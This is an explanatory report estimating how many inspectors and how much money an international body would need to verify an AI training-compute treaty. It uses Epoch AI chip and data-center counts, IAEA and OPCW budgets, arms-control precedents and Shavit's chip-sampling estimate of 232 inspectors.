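# How many staff and how much money would it take to verify an AI treaty?

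## What a treaty body would have to check

Most writing on how to verify an AI treaty is about an agreement in which states promise that nobody on their territory will train an AI model above an agreed size, and let an international organization check that they keep the promise. No such treaty exists. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. Training the most capable models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that can draw as much power as a city. This concentration of hardware is the main reason people think checking is possible. A handful of companies design the chips, each chip costs about as much as a car, and the buildings are visible in satellite images.

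Only a few authors have estimated how many staff and how much money a verification body, the organization that checks compliance, would need. This is a narrower question than whether states would accept such a body. Some authors reason by analogy from the budgets of existing arms inspectorates. Others build a bottom-up estimate from the number of sites, visits and days per visit, and the equipment needed. Readers can examine and change the inputs to a bottom-up estimate, but the result depends heavily on what the author assumes the body has to check.

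### The assumed treaty

The estimates assume roughly the same treaty design. The treaty sets a training threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run is either illegal or must be declared. Each state declares its large data centers, including their locations and the chips inside them. The verification body checks these declarations and looks for undeclared data centers, which are sites that hold covered chips but that no state has reported.

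*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect much the same two targets, unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three need inspectors to have access to data centers, chip factories or the offices of AI developers. The remaining two, location tracking and automatic reporting, work through the chips themselves and need rules on how manufacturers design them. The first group mostly needs desk analysts, the second needs inspectors who travel, and the third needs engineers and a hardware budget, so an estimate that counts only inspectors leaves out seven of the ten methods.

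The split between declared and undeclared sites has a long history in nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states under the nonproliferation treaties report their nuclear material and how international inspectors then measure it. Inspectors also follow up tips about undeclared sites, often from national intelligence agencies. Baker's account suggests that a budget for checking only declared sites would be inadequate. The International Atomic Energy Agency's older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

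Declared sites are also harder to inspect under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't check a past computation unless the chips kept a record of it. Wasil and colleagues therefore expect data center inspections to catch illegal training only if the treaty also requires chips with some form of activity log. Without logs, inspectors would mainly learn how many chips are in the building.

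### From a threshold to chips and days

The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations, that its chips perform. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Wasil and colleagues. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI chips and data centers, estimates that the largest known run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about fifty times as many.

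Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from published specifications, and real performance can differ.

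Suppose a treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure that Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses for conversions. Chips do not hold their peak through a whole run, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40 percent of it, which is an assumption, one H100 does about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 6.8 × 10¹⁹ per day. Dividing the threshold by that daily figure gives 1.46 million chip-days:

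- 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 146 days.
- 100,000 would reach it in about 15 days.
- The largest site in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and would need about one day.

If the chips run at 20 percent of peak, each duration doubles. A lower threshold shortens the durations. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips would reach it in 15 days.

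These durations affect staffing because they determine how often the body must check each site. Inspectors who visit a 100,000-chip site once a quarter could easily arrive after an illegal run has begun and ended. The body could visit more often, station inspectors there, or require hardware that records what the chips did between visits, and each option costs a different amount. The threshold also determines which sites the body must monitor. If it is low, small clusters could exceed it, so many more buildings come into scope.

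### Chips sampled, sites visited, posts staffed

A bottom-up estimate has to multiply something by something, and the published ones do not all start from the same unit.

Inspectors could draw a random sample of the declared chips and examine each one, or a record taken from it, for signs of a forbidden run. If a fraction *f* of all chips took part in the run, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a run that used 100,000 chips from a stock of 20 million, *f* is 0.5 percent, and a sample of about 600 chips gives a 95 percent chance of detection. If the stock doubles and the illegal run stays the same size, the sample has to double too. Spreading the same chips over twice as many buildings adds travel but doesn't change the sample size. The result holds only if every chip used in the run carries readable evidence and the list of chips is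 complete, and neither condition is met today.

Estimated by site, the annual workload in inspector-days is the number of sites multiplied by visits per site, inspectors per visit and days per visit. The number of chips in each building matters mainly because it affects how long a visit takes. A small site costs nearly as much to inspect as a large one, because much of the cost is travel, preparation and writing the report.

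Keeping one inspector at a site at all hours would take about five and a half people, not counting staff to analyze the findings. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 200 eight-hour days covers 1,600 of them.

The gap between the three is large even when they cover the same treaty. Imagine 200 declared sites, with inputs chosen only for illustration:

| What the estimate counts | Illustrative workload | Person-years per year |
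|---|---|---|
| Chips sampled | 600 chips a month, half a working day each | 18 |
| Sites visited | 4 visits a year, 4 inspectors, 5 days each | 80 |
| Posts staffed at all hours | 2 posts per site | 2,190 |

A person-year is one employee's working time over one year. No published proposal supplies the inputs for this table, which leaves out analysts, managers and the search for undeclared sites. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they assume different levels of trust in chip records. The sampling design needs logs that a hostile state cannot forge. Inspectors posted at the door all year can see trucks leave with chips even if the logs are forged, but they cannot tell what a rack is computing by looking at it.

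### The world's stock of AI chips

The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center*. In January, Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put the total at more than 15 million. *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66 percent of their capacity.

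The number of chips and their total in H100-equivalents will diverge as chips get faster, so an estimate has to state which one it uses. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* values that shipment at 2 million H100-equivalents, which is the figure that would count toward a treaty limit. An inspector with a list of serial numbers would have to find 800,000 chips.

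Both totals are estimates from company earnings, analyst reports and press coverage, and most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. The totals are meant to cover chips that buyers have received, some of which may not be installed yet. They do not subtract retired chips, and they omit smaller chip designers. These errors are tolerable for a staffing estimate because they are smaller than the disagreement over how the treaty body should work.

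Growth in the stock of chips is a bigger problem. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI notes that the rate was closer to six times a year in 2023. A sample size calculated for the stock of early 2026 would be too small to detect the same illegal run a year later.

AI hardware is concentrated, which should make a first round of declarations easier. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that, since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. It also calculates that five large cloud and internet companies held about 71 percent of the world's capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Declarations from two governments and a few firms could therefore cover most of the chips, though the rest could still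 be spread across a great many sites.

### How many sites, and how large

The current Epoch AI database covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has the most computing capacity. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second with the equivalent of 1.019 million H100 chips, and an Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle has the equivalent of 818,000.

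A "site" in this count can include several buildings, because Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and stand within about 10 kilometers of each other. The Abilene site has 824 megawatts of IT power. With overhead added, that implies seven or eight buildings at Epoch's figure of 147 megawatts each. Anyone who budgets one visit per site should specify whether inspectors have to go through every building.

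The number of covered sites depends on the treaty's size threshold. In June 2026 Epoch AI published capacities for 56 sites, 39 of which had working chips by 11 June. The table below shows the number of them by size. The megawatt figures are rough estimates from capacity, based on the power and capacity of today's five largest sites; older chips would need more power for the same capacity.

| Minimum size in H100-equivalents | Approximate IT power | Sites at or above it | Their combined capacity |
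|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 400–630 MW | 4 | 2.5 million |
| 250,000 | 200–320 MW | 9 | 4.2 million |
| 100,000 | 80–130 MW | 25 | 6.8 million |
| 50,000 | 40–65 MW | 34 | 7.5 million |
| No minimum | – | 39 | 7.7 million |

A treaty that covered only sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would inspect 25 of the sites in the table, which hold nearly all of the capacity listed there but less than half of the world's. Epoch looks for large sites first and acknowledges that it misses many below 100 megawatts. The world's stock in March was 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so at least 12.5 million were outside these 39 sites or not yet installed. If the missing capacity were in sites of 50,000 each, there would be 250 more sites, and at 5,000 each there would be 2,500. One proposal would cover any site with more than 16 chips, and no public count exists at that scale.

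Coverage has improved since then. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered about 44 percent of the world's capacity in September, with 86 sites, and 45 percent in November, with a wide 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Some of the 99 sites are probably still under construction, since the database includes data centers once building work has begun. A verification body would still want those sites on its list, because inspectors can learn a building's layout more easily before the racks are installed.

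A fixed minimum also covers more sites every year. In the June data, five sites had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025, compared with 25 a year later. According to two Epoch AI analyses, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months in computing capacity and every ten months in power. The rates differ because newer chips do more computing per watt, so a minimum set in megawatts would add new sites more slowly than one set in H100-equivalents. It would also let owners increase a site's computing capacity by replacing the chips, without using more power. A 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, which limits the number of possible owners for now.

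The range of 100 to 1,000 large data centers that Baker used in 2023 predates Epoch's site-by-site data, and the industry was smaller then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large US sites in its new public database held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the world's total. By June 2026, the four largest sites together held as much computing power as those 13 had. The old range may still be right for some minimum site size, but a current estimate should state its minimum and count the sites that meet it.

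### The Chinese data

The public record is weakest on China, and a treaty of this kind would make little sense without China. If China held 10 percent of the March stock, it would have about 2 million H100-equivalents. The June list had one Chinese site, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, with about 130,000. In November Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Its summary puts the site at 7 percent of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Together the two sites account for little more than a tenth of the 2 million.

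Another Epoch database, *GPU clusters*, does include Chinese systems, but it anonymizes them and rounds their specifications, and in March 2025 it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total cluster performance. It can help a planner estimate national totals, but not the number of separate sites. Epoch's better method relies on permits, company statements and satellite images, and permits and company statements are much easier to get in some countries than in others.

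Smuggling makes the Chinese figure even harder to verify. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which it calculates would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. The people who hold these chips have reasons not to declare them, and the Chinese government may not know where all of them are. Even an honest declaration could therefore omit several hundred thousand chips.

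States would have to declare the addresses of large, legal sites, which outsiders now guess from cooling units and substations. These declarations would fill many of the gaps in the data, so the cost of checking those sites is easier to estimate than it appears from present data. The cost of searching for other sites is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many suspicious buildings analysts would have to rule out.

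No published estimate appears to itemize the full budget of a verification body, including inspectors, analysts, technicians, equipment, travel and administration. Wasil and colleagues describe verification methods but leave the design of the institution to later work. Baker gives rough figures for direct inspection costs, which he expects to be similar to or lower than what states accepted for nuclear nonproliferation. Complete budgets exist for the organizations that already inspect nuclear and chemical sites.

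## What existing arms inspectorates need in staff and money

Writers on AI treaties usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind when they describe a verification body. Baker and the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit both compare AI inspection with the agency's work. The IAEA applies safeguards, which are checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It publishes its staff numbers, spending and workload, so anyone can estimate what an inspection visit costs.

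### The IAEA's workload

In 2023 the IAEA had 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days carrying out 3,136 verifications in the field. The safeguards department had 848 staff and €190 million to spend, of which €162 million came from the regular budget and €28 million from extra contributions. The workload was similar in 2024, when the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 places in 190 states.

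Most of the department's staff are not inspectors. An IAEA bulletin with figures for 2021 describes a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to sites, out of about 870 staff. The headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number, perhaps because it includes people who travel less. The choice changes the ratios by about a quarter:

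| 2023 workload and spending | With 275 inspectors | With 350 inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications per inspector | 11.4 | 9.0 |
| Days in the field per inspector | 52 | 41 |
| Other safeguards staff per inspector | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Spending per inspector | €690,000 | €540,000 |

The average facility had 2.3 verifications and 10.5 days of inspectors' time in the year, at a cost of about €139,000. The average verification took 4.6 days of inspectors' time and cost about €61,000. These averages cover very different places, from large fuel plants to sites that hold a little uranium, and the costs include all of the department's spending, not just what it spent directly on visits.

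The low number of field days per inspector matters most for an AI estimate. The earlier illustration of 200 data centers converted 16,000 days on site into 80 person-years by assuming that inspectors spend every working day there. IAEA inspectors spend about 52 days a year in the field, because they also prepare visits, review camera images, write reports and help to assess whole states. At that rate, 16,000 days would take about 310 inspectors. With the IAEA's ratio of other staff to inspectors, an AI inspectorate would employ about 950 people. Both figures assume that the IAEA counts each inspector's days separately, so that two people on site for one day count as two days.

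The agency spreads its visits unevenly. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report by its director general, describes the procedure for states that accept its wider inspection powers and have a clean record. Staff list the paths by which the state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They then set a detection goal for each path and choose the visits and other checks needed to meet it. Paths that are short or involve more sensitive material get more attention. The shortest category covers paths that would take two years or less. Since a large data center could finish an illegal training run within weeks, nearly every path in a similar scheme for AI would fall into that category.

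### Where the money goes

In *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, which is 39 percent of its operational regular budget. The three divisions that carry out inspections get only 40 percent of that money:

| Nuclear verification, 2026 | € million |
|---|---|
| Three inspection divisions | 68.6 |
| Instruments | 25.0 |
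| Information and communication technology | 18.2 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 |
| Concepts and planning | 9.5 |
| Special projects and other verification | 5.1 |

An estimate that covered only inspectors and their travel would therefore need to be multiplied by about 2.5 to match the full budget. An AI body would not analyze uranium samples, but it would need people who can interpret chip records, and it could easily spend more on instruments.

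The annual figures also depend on equipment bought in earlier years. In June 2025 the IAEA's safeguards equipment register listed about 55,600 items. They had cost the agency more than €259 million, about one and a half times its 2026 verification budget. The agency expects replacing its equipment to cost more from the late 2020s than states have contributed for this in the past. A new body would have to buy its first set of equipment before it could inspect much.

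A stand-alone inspectorate would cost more than the €171.4 million the IAEA budgets for nuclear verification. The agency budgets another €94.6 million for general management, legal services and administration. With a proportional share of that added, nuclear verification would cost about €219 million. States also provide help that doesn't appear in the budget. The agency sends samples to a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in member states and the European Commission, and it trains inspectors at nuclear plants that governments make available. National authorities keep the nuclear accounts that inspectors check.

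The budget also reflects what states were willing to pay. The IAEA proposed a 2026–2027 budget that would have kept pace with inflation, but member states held it at the 2025 level in cash terms, 3.8 percent a year below the proposal. At the time, the agency was reporting record amounts of nuclear material under safeguards. Its new procedure for planning inspections hardly changed the total number of field activities, which the director general's report describes as consistent with the need to stay within existing resources. Dividing the budget by the number of visits therefore gives the cost of the present service, which may be less than the cost of adequate verification.

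Training limits how quickly an inspectorate can grow. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course. Eleven people finished it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven began in March. With two classes of that size a year, training 275 inspectors would take more than twelve years. The IAEA can keep classes small because it only has to replace people who leave. A new body could run larger classes, but it would need experienced teachers and operators willing to host training in their data centers.

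### Cameras and seals have not reduced visits

The IAEA has decades of experience with equipment that works while inspectors are away. In 2023 it had 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities and checked 26,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. Many facilities send their data directly to Vienna or a regional office, so inspectors don't have to travel to collect it. At seven facilities in Canada, the agency has approved software that picks out relevant camera images and substantially reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing them.

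If this equipment replaced visits, the number of visits should have fallen as more facilities sent data remotely. IAEA figures for 2018 allow a rough comparison with 2023:

| | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,314 | 1,367 | +4% |
| Nuclear material, in significant quantities | 212,814 | 235,939 | +11% |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 165 | +20% |
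| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 3,136 | +4% |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | +5% |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. Visits grew at the same pace as the number of places under safeguards, even though remote monitoring spread much faster. This comparison doesn't show how many trips the equipment saved, because the agency might have needed even more visits without it, particularly as the amount of material grew by 11 percent. But given these figures, it would be risky to assume that monitoring hardware in data centers would cut the number of inspectors soon after a treaty began. Technicians also have to travel to install and maintain the equipment.

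According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, 183 of that year's 3,011 verifications, or about 6 percent, were "complementary accesses", for which a state must let inspectors in within 24 hours and sometimes within two hours. This gives a planner some idea of how many unscheduled visits a mature inspectorate makes when relations are reasonably normal.

### Chemical inspectors and their pay

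The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the global ban on chemical weapons. It has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari wrote after a two-day research event that Uppsala University held in April 2026. Their article doesn't give the OPCW's budget or number of visits, so the cost per inspector can't be calculated from it. They consider the OPCW the best institutional model for an AI inspectorate, especially because of how it involves industry.

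The OPCW also limits how long its staff can stay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the limit at seven years and write that it already drives away expertise. With 100 inspectors, the organization has to replace at least 14 a year even if nobody leaves early.

Pay could be a larger problem for an AI body. The same paper puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Raising the pay of 275 inspectors from the middle of the first range to the bottom of the second would add about $109 million a year, more than the IAEA's three inspection divisions cost. But much of the work, such as checking serial numbers against a list, wouldn't require knowing how to train a model, and a body could keep a small group of engineers for the hard cases. A cost estimate should therefore include separate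 numbers for engineers and other inspectors.

### Thirty people at one factory

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah. These inspections are the clearest precedent for continuous presence, which means stationing inspectors at a site at all hours.

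If all thirty inspectors stayed through the year, monitoring one gate at Votkinsk took 10,950 inspector-days annually. That is about three quarters of the 14,302 days that IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023 for all 1,367 of their facilities and locations. Posting thirty inspectors at each of the 25 largest data centers on Epoch AI's June list would take 750 people, not counting those needed to search for undeclared sites.

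The full-time post at Votkinsk worked because the inspectors had a simple task. They were checking for missiles, which are large and had to leave by road or rail. Each government also had only one such factory to watch, so neither had to decide whether a hundred such posts would be worth the cost.

### A range from other organizations' budgets

Justin Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024) is the broadest published comparison of costs. Curl, then a law student at Harvard, reviewed the budgets of 20 international organizations and sorted them into six groups by what they do. Annual spending ranges from $10 million on the UN's climate science panel to $3 billion on the International Space Station. He used these budgets to estimate what an AI organization in each group would cost. One that gathered scientific opinion would need about $5 million to $50 million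 a year, and one that enforced standards about $50 million to $500 million.

The IAEA's safeguards spending falls inside the second range, as expected, since Curl names the agency as the usual example of a body that enforces standards. His range isn't a bottom-up estimate, because it doesn't depend on what the treaty requires. It would be the same for 25 data centers as for 2,500, and the same whether inspectors came once a year or stayed permanently. Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies".

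The estimate also depends heavily on which budget it is based on. The IAEA's total regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, about 2.6 times the part for nuclear verification, because the agency also works on reactor safety, cancer care and farming. An estimate with a tenfold range is wide enough to cover that difference, but too wide to help a government choose between two inspection plans.

Curl's figures are more useful for judging whether cost would prevent a treaty, though he thinks politics is the bigger obstacle. He suggests that a body could charge companies for audits. If about 45 companies paid around $200,000 each, it would collect roughly $10 million a year, which would cover only a small part of the cost of an inspectorate the size of the IAEA's.

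### Who employs the inspectors

Curl's comparison includes only international organizations, but many arms treaties have not used one. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues and also from the Uppsala event, analyzed 99 inspection arrangements in 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two parties, each side sent its own inspectors. The parties also sent their own inspectors in 53 percent of the arrangements with more than two parties, and international bodies carried out the inspections in the others. If the United States and China followed the two-party pattern in an AI treaty, the two governments would employ most of the inspectors, and a budget for the joint office would not include them.

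International bodies tend to get the difficult cases. Chennery and colleagues found that they ran only 21 percent of the arrangements in the data but were responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, using the same 99 arrangements, found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors. Thirteen challenge inspections are too few for firm conclusions, and the database records what treaties provide for, which can differ from what happened.

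Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing AI laboratories under two-party agreements and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think two-party agreements would not be enough and want a new organization from the start. It would rely first on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and would also visit the largest sites and any site where the data looked odd. That design would shift the budget toward analysts and equipment, though they do not specify its staffing.

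### Three visits or seven

A bottom-up estimate needs a number of visits, and governments have rarely let technical staff set that number. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need some on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, an American website on defense policy, neither figure came from a technical calculation. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, and the Soviet Union also had to consider what foreign inspectors might learn on its territory. The talks on a full ban failed, partly over other issues such as inspection procedures, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

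Four extra inspections a year would have cost too little to be the obstacle. Even if each had taken ten times as long as an average IAEA verification does today, they would have added about 180 days of inspectors' time a year, less than one person-year. The number of visits to data centers could be just as contentious, because an inspector who checks how a company uses its chips may also learn how it trains its models, or which sites are used for military work.

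Politics also explains much of the variation between treaties. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they provide for verification. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, while START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The scores depend on their chosen weights, and inspectors can get less access than a treaty promises.

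Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of every site except the Bushehr power plant, according to a joint statement to the agency's board in June 2026 (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Iran's agreement with the agency was still in force, and a larger budget would not have got the inspectors in. The agency could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about previously declared nuclear material that inspectors had been unable to check, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

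## Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimated that an AI treaty would need about 232 inspectors worldwide to catch training runs of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. He based this on the number of chips they would have to examine. The estimate appears in a footnote, as the paper is mostly about how the checks could work. Chinchilla is a language model, published in 2022, that took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

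### What chips record and what inspectors do

Shavit wants chips to keep evidence of the training they do. While a chip trains a model, its memory holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would briefly pause the chip at random times and save a copy of those weights, called a weight snapshot. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could swap in false weights just before a snapshot.

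The owner stores the snapshot. The firmware records only its hash, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, but any change to the snapshot would give a different hash. Inspectors can therefore tie a developer to one snapshot without seeing the model.

Inspectors would pick chips at random from a register of all AI chips. They would do three things with each one:

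- compare its serial number with the register, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold it
- copy the hashes
- look for signs that somebody has tampered with the logging

The developer then has to match each hash to a training record, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. The record shows how large the run was. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as it would be in a financial audit.

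Ideally the chips would report their logs remotely, but an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections. Most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could see, so inspectors need to examine some chips in person. They only need to examine enough to find one from each illegal run.

### The equation

Shavit's equation gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period. He writes it as one expression. It is easier to read with one part, *q*, taken out:

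```
s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) ] × (Tₘ / T)

where q = [ H / (a × T × C) ] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value behind the 232 inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to inspect per monitoring period | About 19,000 (the result) |
| *p* | Detection probability | 0.9 |
| *H* | Size of the run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| *a* | FLOP one chip can do per day | 2.6 × 10²⁰, three times an H100 |
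| *C* | Chips in the stock | 10 million |
| *T* | Length of the run, in days | Barely affects the result |
| *T*ₘ | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| *f* | Snapshots each chip saves per day, on average | 0.1 |

The footnote doesn't repeat the value of *f*. The table uses the 0.1 that Shavit assumes elsewhere, which reproduces his result.

*q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot of it. Finishing the run in *T* days takes *H*/(*aT*) chips, and dividing that number by *C* gives their share of the stock. The expression with *e* is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, that chance is 95 percent.

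The chance that a sample of *s* chips misses the run is (1 − *q*)ˢ. A run of *T* days spans *T*/*T*ₘ rounds of sampling, so the chance that every round misses it is (1 − *q*) raised to the power *sT*/*T*ₘ. This must be at most 1 − *p*, and solving for *s* gives the equation.

A developer who spread the footnote's run over a year would need only about 105 of the world's 10 million chips, and inspectors would have to find at least one of them. To do that, they would need to examine about 19,000 chips every 30 days. The earlier illustration required a sample of only 600 because 100,000 chips took part in the illegal run. Over a year, inspectors would examine 232,000 chips. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which gives 232 inspectors. He compares this with the 280 active inspectors that the IAEA had in 2021.

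With Shavit's values for *p*, *f* and *T*ₘ, the equation gives a yearly sample of about 884 divided by the number of days the entire stock of chips would need to complete the run. In the footnote's case, the stock would need five and a half minutes. The number of chips and their speed matter only when multiplied together, so 10 million chips at three times the speed of an H100 require the same sample as 30 million H100s.

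### Fast runs, slow runs and runs just over the limit

A developer might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. This makes the chips harder to find, but the run also goes through more rounds of sampling. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

Shavit proves that splitting a run over more chips to finish sooner cannot lower the chance of detection either, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips. For example, 100,000 H100s at full speed could do 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours, and about 10,900 of them (11 percent) would save a snapshot in that time. If 3,900 chips did the same run over 30 days, about 3,700 would save one. Inspectors can therefore come weeks after a short run and still catch it, provided the logs survive.

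The 90 percent guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. If the treaty allows 10²⁵ FLOP, a snapshot from the first 10²⁵ doesn't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, and only later snapshots do. To get the same assurance for a run of 10²⁵, states would have to set the limit at half that, and the body would need about 463 inspectors. Shavit doubts that the weaker assurance just above the limit matters much, since models improve slowly with added computing.

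Raising the detection probability to 99 percent would also take about 463 inspectors. Checking every week instead of every 30 days would take about 437, unless the chips saved snapshots more often. The 30 days start when the run ends, and by the time they are up the developer may have copied the finished model elsewhere. To catch runs earlier, Shavit would design the sampling to detect runs at a fraction of the limit, which increases the sample in proportion.

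### Larger runs need fewer inspectors

Shavit calculated the yearly number of samples for three existing models and three projected ones, using the speed of an H100. The existing models included GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and PaLM, Google's from 2022. The projected models were versions of Chinchilla scaled up to 280 billion, one trillion and ten trillion parameters.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in a year | Samples a year, 100,000 chips | Samples a year, 10 million chips |
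|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | – | 58 |

To catch a training run of a given size, inspectors have to examine roughly the same share of chips whether the stock is large or small. They would have to examine about a quarter of all chips every year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, but under 1 percent for one the size of Chinchilla-280B. At the Chinchilla-280B threshold, one inspector could handle a company with 100,000 H100s. The whole world would need 77 inspectors at Shavit's rate, and three times as many once chips are three times as fast.

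Shavit samples the world's chips as a single stock because a government could make several companies contribute a few chips each to one run. Since the sample grows in proportion to the stock, this requires inspecting no more chips than auditing every owner separately to the same standard.

### The estimate with today's chips

Shavit's 10 million fast chips were more than five times the number that existed in 2022. They are equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so using that total would give fewer inspectors than Shavit's 232. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running then, but a treaty would have to count chips in warehouses too.

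The figures below come from putting 20 million H100s into Shavit's equation and leaving his other assumptions unchanged. They don't appear in any published source.

| Size of run to catch, in FLOP | Samples a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,530,000 | 1,530 |
| 10²⁵ | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10²⁶ | 15,300 | 15 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,530 | 1.5 |

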